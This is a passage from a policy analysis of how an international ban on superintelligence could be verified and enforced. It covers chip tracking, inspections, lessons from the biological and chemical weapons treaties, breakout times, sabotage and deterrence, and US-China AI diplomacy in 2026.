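The time available to catch a forbidden training run depends on how many chips it uses. In real training, an H100-class chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a run of C operations on N chips takes C/(5 × 10¹⁴ × N) seconds. The table assumes that the chips work together efficiently.

| Chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²³ operations | 10²² operations |
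|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 5 months | 2 weeks |
| 100 | 8 months | 23 days | 2 days |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 2 days | 6 hours |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 6 hours | 33 minutes |

A site with 10,000 chips could complete a forbidden training run over a weekend. Inspectors would have to watch such a site continuously, because weekly visits would come too late. A site with 1,000 chips could complete a run between monthly visits. Owners of 16 chips would need four years, during which an informer might come forward or somebody might notice the purchase.

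The same formula gives the smallest hidden site that inspectors must be able to find. If they take a year to discover a site, they must be able to find any unmonitored group of more than about 63 chips, because a group that size could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in that time. If they take three months, the threshold is about 250 chips. MIRI's limit of 16 chips therefore leaves a reasonable margin for a run of this size, but a cheat could combine many groups of 16, so inspectors would also have to look for links between them.

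Inspectors would have little trouble finding data centres that use as much power as a city. They would have to spend most of their effort on far smaller sites, such as university clusters, company server rooms and rented warehouses with a few hundred chips each.

### Methods for checking an AI ban

Scher and Thiergart assumed that the cheating party would be a well-funded government and that political leaders strongly wanted an agreement. They judged that countries could probably verify many AI agreements even at short notice, but that most of the methods they examined would first need years of research.

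| Method | What it could establish | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site and installing cameras | Declared chips stay where they are | Could start at once | Misses undeclared chips |
| Chips that report their location | Chips have not moved to another country | Needs new or modified chips | An owner might extract the secret key |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | The groups are not training a large model together | Needs minor changes to existing equipment | Newer training methods may communicate less |
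| Re-running samples of declared work | The operator's records are true | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Samples may contain secrets |
| Tamper-proof processors beside the chips | Each chip is doing what its owner declared | Needs development and testing | A state may defeat the protection |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Nobody is running a secret project or forbidden research | Already in use for other treaties | People may be too frightened to talk |

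#### Tracking chips

Inspectors could begin by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure no chips are removed. This requires no new technology, but governments would have to let foreigners into some of their most sensitive buildings.

Chips that report their own location would reduce the need for site visits. Servers around the world would send a chip a message and time its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key. If the owner extracted the key, another device could answer in its place while the chip was used elsewhere. Existing chips may not protect the key well enough from a government that has the chips in its possession.

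#### Checking how owners use their chips

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what they are being used for. Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators keep a record of every job and show that too little computing time is unaccounted for to fit a forbidden run. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations uses about 560,000 chip-hours, while a data centre with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. The operator would have to account for more than 99.9% of the year's chip-hours to rule out a single such run.

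Inspectors could test the records by re-running some of the declared jobs and comparing results. If an operator falsified a share f of equal-sized entries and inspectors re-ran n entries at random, the chance of catching at least one false entry would be 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A single forbidden run at that data centre would take up about 0.063% of the year's computing, so inspectors would need to re-run about 4,700 entries for a 95% chance of catching it. Computers could do this automatically, but only in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak the samples, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

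Limiting the connections between groups of chips looks more practical. Suppose a group of 128 chips runs a model for 10,000 people, each receiving 50 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. At four bytes per token, the group sends out about two megabytes a second. To train a model with 100 billion parameters, the group would have to exchange corrections for the whole model with other groups, or about 200 gigabytes each time. One exchange would take about 28 hours over the same connection, and training may need many thousands. Inspectors could install and guard a slow connection without seeing any code, so this method largely avoids exposing secrets. It would fail if developers learned to train well with far fewer or smaller exchanges.

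The most ambitious idea is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could take snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job and control which other chips the AI chip can contact. An enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues still expected the treaty's members to have to develop such devices, and proposed giving inspectors continuous physical access until the devices were ready.

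Scher and Thiergart argue that giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing verification technology. They are right about the engineering, but Coe and Vaynman's history suggests that rivals refuse this access. If governments signed a treaty before the verification devices were ready, they would therefore have to grant the most access at the start, when trust between them was lowest.

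#### Interviews and whistleblowers

Checking limits on research would depend mainly on information from people. Inspectors could interview researchers about their own work and that of former colleagues, and a treaty could offer rewards and asylum to those who reported violations. Scher and Thiergart consider such methods likely to work. The same methods could help inspectors find hidden chips, since a forbidden project needs engineers, electricians and buyers, any of whom might report it.

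A researcher in the United States can report a treaty violation to a journalist or a court with some hope of protection, while one in China risks much more. An absence of reports from China would therefore be weaker evidence of compliance than an absence of reports from the United States. Interviewing Chinese researchers abroad, without Chinese officials in the room, would help if Beijing allowed it.

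AI itself might help enforce an agreement. Developers could train models to refuse work that violates it, which would slow a secret project that relied on such models to write its code. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably feasible for present systems after a few years of work. A government could evade it by using a model without that training, and for much more capable systems the task is nearly as hard as making superintelligence safe. They also suggest that a model both sides trusted could inspect secret code and report only whether it broke the rules. Each side would first have to confirm that the other had not tampered with the model.

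### Is AI closer to chemistry or biology?

Checking an AI ban that began soon would be more like checking the chemical weapons ban than the biological one. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and producing nerve agents on a large scale takes tonnes of ingredients. Inspectors can check the quantities of both. Chips are in one respect easier to trace than chemicals, because few factories make them. But the CWC's methods would be too weak for AI. The CWC leaves most plants uninspected for years and can tolerate some cheating, whereas one hidden training run might defeat the purpose of an AI ban. The largest data centres would therefore need inspectors or sealed instruments at all times.

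Limits on AI research are already closer to the biological case. As with work on germs, the prohibited knowledge overlaps with ordinary science, the experiments can be small, and anyone who keeps one copy of the result can reproduce it.

Hardware would also become harder to find as training became more efficient. Each tenfold fall in the compute needed for a dangerous system cuts the size of the site that inspectors must find to a tenth. If training takes 10²⁴ operations, inspectors who want a year's warning must find groups of about 63 chips. At 10²³ operations they must find groups of six, and at 10²² a single chip can finish in less than eight months. By then inspectors would be looking for something as small as a biological laboratory, in far more places, and the machines might be ordinary office equipment.

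Compliance would be easier to check if the treaty were agreed early. If it took effect while dangerous training still needed thousands of chips, those chips could be registered before they spread. The limits on research, if they held, would then keep checking from becoming harder too quickly. A treaty that came ten years later might have to rely mostly on informers and spies, as governments now do to find secret biological weapons.

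## Cheating, enforcement and the use of force

Inspections deter cheating only if other states act on the findings. Members have violated both the BWC and the CWC, some for years, and other governments' responses have ranged from private complaints to cruise missile strikes. Both treaties are still in force, and no state has left either. An AI ban might fail under the same amount of cheating, because a single secret project could produce the AI it prohibits.

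### Violations of the two treaties

The Soviet Union committed the largest known violation of the BWC. Soon after signing the treaty, it expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, and hid much of the work inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists argued for years over whether to believe them. Western governments grasped the size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. They complained to Moscow in private, and in 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. Russia then let American and British experts visit some civilian sites, but the visits stopped within a few years and never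 included the military laboratories.

Syria used chemical weapons both before and after it promised to give them up. According to the Carnegie Council, there was credible evidence by late 2012 of chemical attacks on rebels. In August 2013 government forces attacked East Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, with sarin and killed more than 1,000 people, mostly civilians. UN inspectors were already in Damascus and soon confirmed that sarin had been used. To avoid American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but did not declare everything. The Carnegie Council cites estimates that the government had carried out at least 50 chemical attacks during the war by 2018.

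The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase after the chemical attack on Khan Sheikhoun in April 2017, and struck three more sites with Britain and France a year later. Russia protected Syria in the UN Security Council. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights only in 2021, and Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in September 2017. Less than six months later, attackers used a Soviet-designed nerve agent against the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after coming across the discarded poison. British scientists identified the agent within days, and more than 20 countries expelled about 150 Russian diplomats. In 2020 a German military laboratory found a similar agent in the Russian opposition leader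 Alexei Navalny, which led to European and American sanctions. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Ukraine has reported thousands of chemical attacks by Russian troops, mostly with riot-control agents, which the CWC forbids in war. Russia denies all of this. In 2023 the other OPCW members declined to re-elect it to their Executive Council.

In 1994, the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed eight people with sarin in the Japanese city of Matsumoto. Police at first suspected a local man, so the cult had almost nine months to prepare its next attack, on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Public sources cited by the Carnegie Council suggest that corrupt Russian officials gave the cult knowledge and training. Police raided its buildings two days after the Tokyo attack, and Japan later executed its leaders. The cult broke Japanese law but not the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds states and was not yet in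 force.

Both treaties survived because no single violation was decisive. Soviet biological weapons could have killed huge numbers of people, but the United States could still deter an attack with its nuclear weapons. Assad's gas helped him against rebels but threatened no major power. The poisonings had few victims. The governments that tolerated the cheating, whose own people had rarely been gassed, could respond slowly or hardly at all and still be better off with the treaties than without them.

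### How much cheating an AI ban could bear

A treaty's tolerance for violations is how much successful cheating it can absorb and still serve its purpose. The CWC has a high tolerance, because ten hidden tonnes of nerve agent, though dangerous, would not cancel the benefit of having destroyed more than 72,000 other tonnes.

Scher and colleagues write that a successful breakout from an AI ban "cannot be allowed to happen even once", and they compare a single superintelligence to a large nuclear war. This standard is very demanding if the ban lasts long enough for several states or groups to attempt one. If each of n independent attempts has a chance s of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

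| Secret attempts during the ban | Chance of at least one success if each has a 10% chance | Highest chance per attempt that keeps the total at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 96% | 0.35% |

An enforcement system that stopped nine out of ten attempts to cheat would be excellent by the standards of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). The same system would probably fail under an AI ban by the tenth attempt, because a single successful violation would be enough to defeat the ban.

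A ban on advanced AI could tolerate almost no cheating under either of two assumptions. The first is that nobody could control a superintelligence, so it would hardly matter who built it or how far ahead they were. The second is that its owner could control it and would become so powerful, so quickly, that no other state could respond.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, give reasons to doubt the second assumption. Between 2022 and 2025, AI advanced at a pace rivals could follow, and China stayed about six months behind the United States. A state that fell behind might steal the finished model, and it could probably protect enough of its nuclear weapons to deter an attack. If cheating gained a state only a few months' lead, other states could detect it, resume their own work and recover most of what they had lost, so a ban could survive much more cheating.

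Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this milder case. A leader and a follower six months behind agree to pause, and the follower considers continuing in secret. If the leader finds out in time, it resumes development too. In Gan's illustrative example, the follower's payoff is 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for being caught in time. A 32% chance of being caught in time is therefore enough to deter the follower, although if it cheated anyway, it would still succeed 68% of the time.

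Deterring a rational cheat can therefore take far less monitoring than stopping one. To hold cheating's success rate to 5%, Gan's formula requires about eight times as much monitoring as deterrence does, more than four times what the two states in his example would be willing to pay for. They can accept the weaker system because a successful cheat would not keep its lead. Even if the follower cheats from the first day of a three-year pause and overtakes the halted leader, the leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts. The follower slows down after overtaking because much of its early speed came from copying the leader.

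Many violations would also fall well short of building a superintelligence. A company might hide a few dozen chips or slightly exceed the limit on training, and a ban could survive this if the limit left a wide margin. If a dangerous system took 10²⁷ operations to train and the limit was 10²⁴, a cheat would have to exceed the limit a thousandfold. But if the compute required fell threefold each year, that margin would be gone in a little over six years, or in less than four if it fell sixfold. The ban could then tolerate almost no violations, even small ones.

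### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state needs to obtain the forbidden system after leaving the agreement, openly or secretly. Other states have to respond within that time. An AI ban that leaves chips in use would have a short breakout time, because a state could expel the inspectors and start training on chips it already had.

China owns roughly 1.1 million of the world's approximately 20 million frontier AI chips, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). If China's chips performed like H100s in real training and could all work together, they would complete 10²⁷ operations in about three weeks. It would actually take longer because the chips are of different kinds and in different places, and engineers would have to connect them and get a large training run working after years without practice.

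| What the treaty leaves in place | What the state would have to do | Rough breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Working chips in monitored data centres | Expel the inspectors, connect the chips and train | Weeks to months |
| Chip factories but few chips | Make new chips, build data centres and train | A year or more |
| Neither chips nor factories | Rebuild the industry first | A decade or more |

The last figure comes from Scher and colleagues, and the others are rough guesses. Even a decade would not be fully reassuring, because a state that had secretly kept some chips would face rivals who had destroyed theirs and could not quickly resume. If every state kept its chips, a cheater could start sooner, but so could the other states.

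A breakout also gets faster during a pause if chips continue to accumulate. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months. A follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, but one that waits two years needs only 5.7. Shorter warning requires more monitoring, and after about 19 months the two states would no longer find the agreement worthwhile. It would last about 26 months if both also did the same verified safety research, or 32 if monitoring cost half as much. If the two began with equal computing power, the follower could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start. All these figures depend on invented values, but a treaty that limits training without limiting the supply of chips clearly becomes easier to break each year.

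Scher and colleagues suggest one way to lengthen the warning time without destroying chips. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that can permanently shut the centres down. Each government would then have to trust its rival not to use the switches in an unrelated crisis, by which time the chips might be running banks and hospitals.

### Export controls and sanctions

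Enforcement could begin before anyone cheats, by keeping chips away from states that refuse to join. The chemical weapons ban has a similar arrangement. In 1985, after investigators found that Iraq had bought ingredients for its chemical weapons through ordinary trade, several countries formed the Australia Group to coordinate their export controls. These controls could make such purchases harder, but many of the same chemicals were available elsewhere.

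Chips are easier to control. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and that TSMC dominates the final step of joining that memory to the processor. Under the regime they describe, governments would track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, refuse almost all transfers elsewhere, and stop production at any factory they could not track. In the worst case, they could halt all new chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these controls to keep working long after searching for hidden chips has become hopeless, because even a secret chip factory would be larger than the sites where chips might be hidden. But they assess only what is technically possible, and leave out the commercial and political obstacles.

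American controls on China show some of those obstacles. In October 2022 the United States stopped sales of the best AI chips to China, where ASML already could not sell its most advanced machines. Nvidia designed slower chips that complied with the rules, and DeepSeek used some of them to train a model not far behind the American ones. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China a better chip, the H200. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but China kept the chips it already had and gained a strong reason to build its own chip industry. The controls would work better under a ban that China had joined, because China could then help keep chips from everyone else.

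Economic sanctions are the next step for a state that already has chips. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran from 2006, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief. North Korea has been under UN sanctions since its first nuclear test in 2006 and has continued to build bombs. Sanctions might persuade a small country dependent on imports to give up an AI project, but this could take nine years, as it did with Iran, and a breakout with existing chips might take months.

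China and the United States could do each other far more economic damage than anyone could do to North Korea, but whichever country inflicted it would suffer too. Both can also veto Security Council sanctions. The penalties for the Salisbury and Navalny poisonings did not make Russia admit to having the nerve agent, let alone hand it over.

### Sabotage and military strikes

A government that could not wait for sanctions might try to sabotage the AI project. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used to destroy Iranian centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in about 2010. An attacker could corrupt the training data, make chips fail or disable the cooling. Large training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, which would help to hide the attack.

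Sabotage would more likely delay a project than end it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) estimates that Stuxnet affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers monitor training closely and save copies of the model along the way, so they could return to the last good copy. In war games about advanced AI, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly. MIRI's analyst had never seen a game in which cyberattacks, or even missile strikes, halted AI development. Games are weak evidence about real attacks, but these results fit what happened after Stuxnet, when Iran rebuilt its centrifuges and then installed many more.

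The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would authorise military strikes as a last resort. A member could use necessary and proportionate force, including cyberattacks and the seizure of chips, if it had credible evidence that anyone was trying to build a superintelligence. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and stop once the danger had passed. It could not use the operation to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

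Strikes of this kind have several precedents. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and one in Syria in 2007. After Iraq obstructed UN inspections, the United States and Britain bombed it for four days in December 1998. In June 2025 Israel attacked many of Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined nine days later. Syria did not rebuild its reactor, but Iraq responded to the 1981 attack by expanding its nuclear programme in secret.

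Strikes also depend on good intelligence. In August 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan because satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons production. Lewis cites this as an extreme example of how hard it is to tell permitted from forbidden work. It would be easy to misjudge a data centre in the same way.

None of the countries in these precedents had nuclear weapons. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had tested a bomb, and decided against it. A strike on Chinese or American data centres today could start a nuclear war. Suppose leaders think a rival's project has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that a strike would have a 50% chance of stopping it. The strike would lower the risk by five percentage points. If they consider a nuclear war equally bad, they should not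 strike when the risk of starting one is above 5%. Leaders who expect superintelligence to kill everyone would accept a far higher risk, so two allied governments with the same evidence could disagree about whether to attack.

### Deterring AI projects with threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose relying on such threats from the start. They think a voluntary halt would fail, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of secret work. A state that expected a rival to build superintelligence would feel threatened whether or not the rival could control it, and would try to disable the project first. If every state knew this, none would have much reason to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

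The threats would escalate, with states first spying on a project, then sabotaging it secretly, then attacking it openly with cyberweapons, and finally bombing data centres or threatening targets unconnected with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the great powers are already in this situation, because nobody can protect a large data centre from modern missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and could bring a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise describes a regime of threatened sabotage as a possible default.

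Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the arrangement safer by agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres away from cities and leaving them unfortified. They compare leaving data centres unfortified to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which kept each superpower vulnerable to the other. States would also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that is only serving customers.

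#### What would trigger an attack?

Wildeford and Delaney object that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear missile launch, so a state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a fleet of AIs designing their successors without human help would be a clear enough signal. They add that vague threats can deter. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has yet shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack.

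MIRI thinks fully automated research would come far too late as a signal, because it might lead to superintelligence before other states could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most forecasts this stage lasts months to years. MIRI also finds the demand for inspections circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to attack but can obtain them only by threatening to attack over something it cannot yet see. The state could instead threaten targets unrelated to the project, but MIRI thinks rivals would resist this as blackmail.

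MIRI has the stronger argument here. Companies already use AI for much of their programming, so a rival's move to fully automated research might not be visible as a single event. MIRI proposes an earlier trigger, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Satellites and inspectors are much more likely to detect these. But a threat to bomb any large new data centre would amount to a ban on most of what AI companies now do.

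#### Would the threat deter anyone?

Critics at RAND, an American research organisation, point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so a state may as well try. If a government valued superintelligence at ten times the cost of the project and saw no danger in it, a 10% chance of getting past the saboteurs would justify the attempt. A threat of further punishment would change this calculation but also bring the two sides closer to war.

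Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threats would be useful even against a determined state. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also reject some comparisons with nuclear deterrence, which threatens punishment after an attack and so requires the victim to know who attacked it. MAIM would disable a project before it succeeded, and this would work even if nobody knew who did it.

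Wildeford and Delaney worry more about what the target would do next. They cite a 2018 American policy document that allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war, in which case its threat to attack would not be credible. Hendrycks and Khoja blame this danger on the race and say that an agreed escalation ladder would reduce it. They are right that a race would be dangerous without MAIM, but they are asking governments to practise attacking each other's most valuable industry and hope that everyone reads the signals correctly.

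Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, splits the case for deterrence into three steps. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he sees a 60% chance that China would attack American projects seriously enough to delay them by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give deterrence about a 25% chance of working. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but a scheme with those odds is a poor substitute for a ban that must not fail even once.

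Others would rather lower the fear that leads to sabotage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also stress resilience, partly so that American AI development can continue. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could commit to not crushing its rivals if it gained a decisive lead. It finds this hard if the rivals are sure of both the lead and the intention, but more promising if they have doubts. These measures might prevent a war over AI, but they would do little about a system that its owner could not control.

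### Small states and great powers

If the United States and China both wanted a ban, they could probably enforce it against most other countries. A small state cannot make advanced chips, so the two countries could cut off its supply, punish it economically and, if necessary, bomb its data centres. In some ways this would be easier than stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, because North Korea could mine its own uranium but would have to smuggle in thousands of chips.

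Koopmanschap and Barten expect each control to become more expensive to enforce as training gets cheaper and the number of possible offenders grows. Eventually the offender might be a company or a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which other governments could not punish with trade sanctions or bombing. Enforcement would then fall to the police in the country where the group operated, and other governments would depend on how well those police did it.

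Even the formal procedure in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would do little against a great power. The treaty's governing council would begin with only two members, the United States and China, and could order a surprise inspection only if both agreed, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The other would be left with the right to use force. The accused state would have promised not to retaliate, but it is hard to imagine either government keeping that promise while missiles were hitting its data centres.

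Supporters of a ban think such a confrontation is unlikely. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even a leader who did not see the danger would hesitate to defy an alliance of great powers that did. *The Closing Window* (2026) concedes that leaders might be reluctant to use force, but suggests that governments worried enough to stop their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the ban on others. Both arguments are more convincing when the offender is a small country than when it is a nuclear power, because a government can be terrified of superintelligence and still judge that striking a nuclear power is more dangerous.

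Lewis concludes that no agreement on AI is possible unless the leaders of the major nuclear powers accept it. Their consent would have to last, because the main penalty they could safely impose on each other is to resume development themselves. In Gan's example, this threat is credible. A state that discovers cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 if it resumes and 0.6 if it waits. He assumes a 40% chance that a race between the two ends in catastrophe. If that chance were above about 53%, with his other values unchanged, the state would do better to stay halted despite the cheating. Governments that greatly feared superintelligence would therefore be more willing to sign a ban but less able to punish a rival who broke it.

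## Negotiating and keeping a treaty

Before the United States and China could enforce an AI ban, their leaders would have to agree on one. Their successors would then have to keep it. Diplomats finished the BWC less than three years after Britain presented the first draft. The CWC took another two decades, largely because governments wanted it to include inspections, which the BWC lacked.

### The BWC: a quick treaty without inspections

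In 1968 Britain proposed negotiating a ban on biological weapons separately from one on chemical weapons, because it expected the biological ban to be easier to agree on. It presented a draft treaty in Geneva on 10 July 1969. The Soviet Union and its allies objected that a separate ban would make chemical weapons look acceptable, and they asked for a treaty on both.

Two decisions ended the deadlock. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon gave up American biological weapons, largely for military reasons, and supported the aims of the British draft. On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand and presented a draft covering only germs and toxins. The two superpowers submitted identical texts that August, and states began signing the treaty on 10 April 1972. The US Senate approved it unanimously in December 1974.

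The superpowers reached agreement partly by dropping the difficult clauses. Britain's first draft would have banned research aimed at making biological weapons and let the UN secretary-general investigate reports of their use, but the final treaty does neither. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto any action.

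The BWC could also begin without some important countries. France and China, both nuclear powers, joined only in 1984, whereas an AI ban could not start without China. Negotiators could probably draft the ban as quickly as the BWC if they left out inspections and limits on research, but after the secret Soviet bioweapons programme, few governments would trust it.

### The CWC: twenty years of bargaining

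The BWC committed its members to keep negotiating about chemical weapons. American and Soviet officials held private talks from 1977 to 1980 and agreed on much of what to ban, but not on inspections. The talks lapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Meanwhile, a Geneva conference of about 40 states, which could decide only by consensus, had taken up the subject.

In April 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush presented an American draft treaty that would let inspectors go almost anywhere at short notice. Soviet leaders had long regarded such inspections as spying, and many observers suspected that Washington expected them to refuse. The United States was still negotiating in December 1987, when it began making chemical weapons again after an 18-year break.

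By then Mikhail Gorbachev had changed the Soviet position. In August 1987 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted challenge inspections with no right of refusal, and in October foreign diplomats visited a Soviet chemical weapons site at Shikhany. Western governments now had to consider letting foreign inspectors into their own secret buildings. The United States retreated from its proposal in 1991, which is one reason a state accused under the CWC can delay access for so long.

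The United States and the Soviet Union, which had the largest stocks of chemical weapons, also began to disarm before the treaty was ready. They agreed to exchange data in 1989, and in June 1990 Bush, now president, and Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. It never took effect, but it made a complete ban seem more realistic. Iraq had killed thousands of Kurds with gas at Halabja in 1988, and in the Gulf War of 1991 American commanders feared that it would gas their troops. In May 1991, Bush dropped the American demands to keep a small reserve of chemical weapons and the right to retaliate with them, both of which had held up the talks.

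The rivals had made agreement possible, but smaller powers helped to finish the text. Australia circulated a complete model treaty in March 1992, and the German chairman, Adolf von Wagner, wrote compromises on the remaining disputes.

#### The Senate vote of 1997

Republican senators nearly stopped the United States from ratifying the CWC, even though Republican administrations had negotiated it. Ratification requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. In September 1996 the Clinton administration called off a vote it expected to lose, after Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, came out against the treaty. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, held the treaty in committee until the following spring.

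Hungary's ratification in October 1996 had meanwhile brought the number of members to 65, enough for the CWC to take effect 180 days later. Unless the United States joined by 29 April 1997, it would have no seat on the OPCW's first Executive Council, and none of the organisation's inspectors would be American. Supporters used this deadline to press for a vote. Clinton accepted 28 conditions, agreed to the reorganisation of foreign policy agencies that Helms had long wanted, and promised to withdraw if other members used the treaty to spread chemical weapons technology. Dole changed his mind the day before the vote. On 24 April the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed.

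The conditions weakened the inspections. One forbids inspectors to send samples from American sites to laboratories abroad, and a 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. An AI ban would probably face similar demands, and it would not have the deadline that helped in 1997. Sixty-five other countries could bring the CWC into force without the United States and penalize it for staying out, but an AI ban without the United States would be nearly pointless.

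### Where AI diplomacy stands

In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi have since agreed to no further limits, but at their Washington summit in September 2026 they set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. By mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

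The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI. A treaty banning superintelligence would therefore need to define the term itself, because otherwise it might seem to ban all chatbots too.

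Both governments had promised another exchange in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that they would share methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any major military action that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is vaguer. Xi calls for more communication about AI safety and for AI to remain "under human control", but the article doesn't mention a military agreement. Trump told NBC that both sides wanted at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed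 what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Other governments have been just as reluctant to set limits. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

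| Step in 2026 | Who took part | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration on human control, 21 September | 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway | A principle that AI must stay under human control |
| Washington summit, September | United States and China | More talks and an incident channel |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |
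| Shenzhen meeting, 19 November | United States and China | By Bessent's account, human involvement in major military actions |
| Guterres's call, 23 November | The UN secretary-general | Nothing, unless governments act on it |
| Bridgetown Call to Action, 23 November | Participants in the Barbados summit | Nothing binding; it urges investment in AI for poorer countries |

None of these steps limits what anyone may develop. Guterres suggested that countries start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). These could support a ban later, because governments need agreed tests to decide where to set a limit. But Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

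### Do the talks meet Lewis's conditions?

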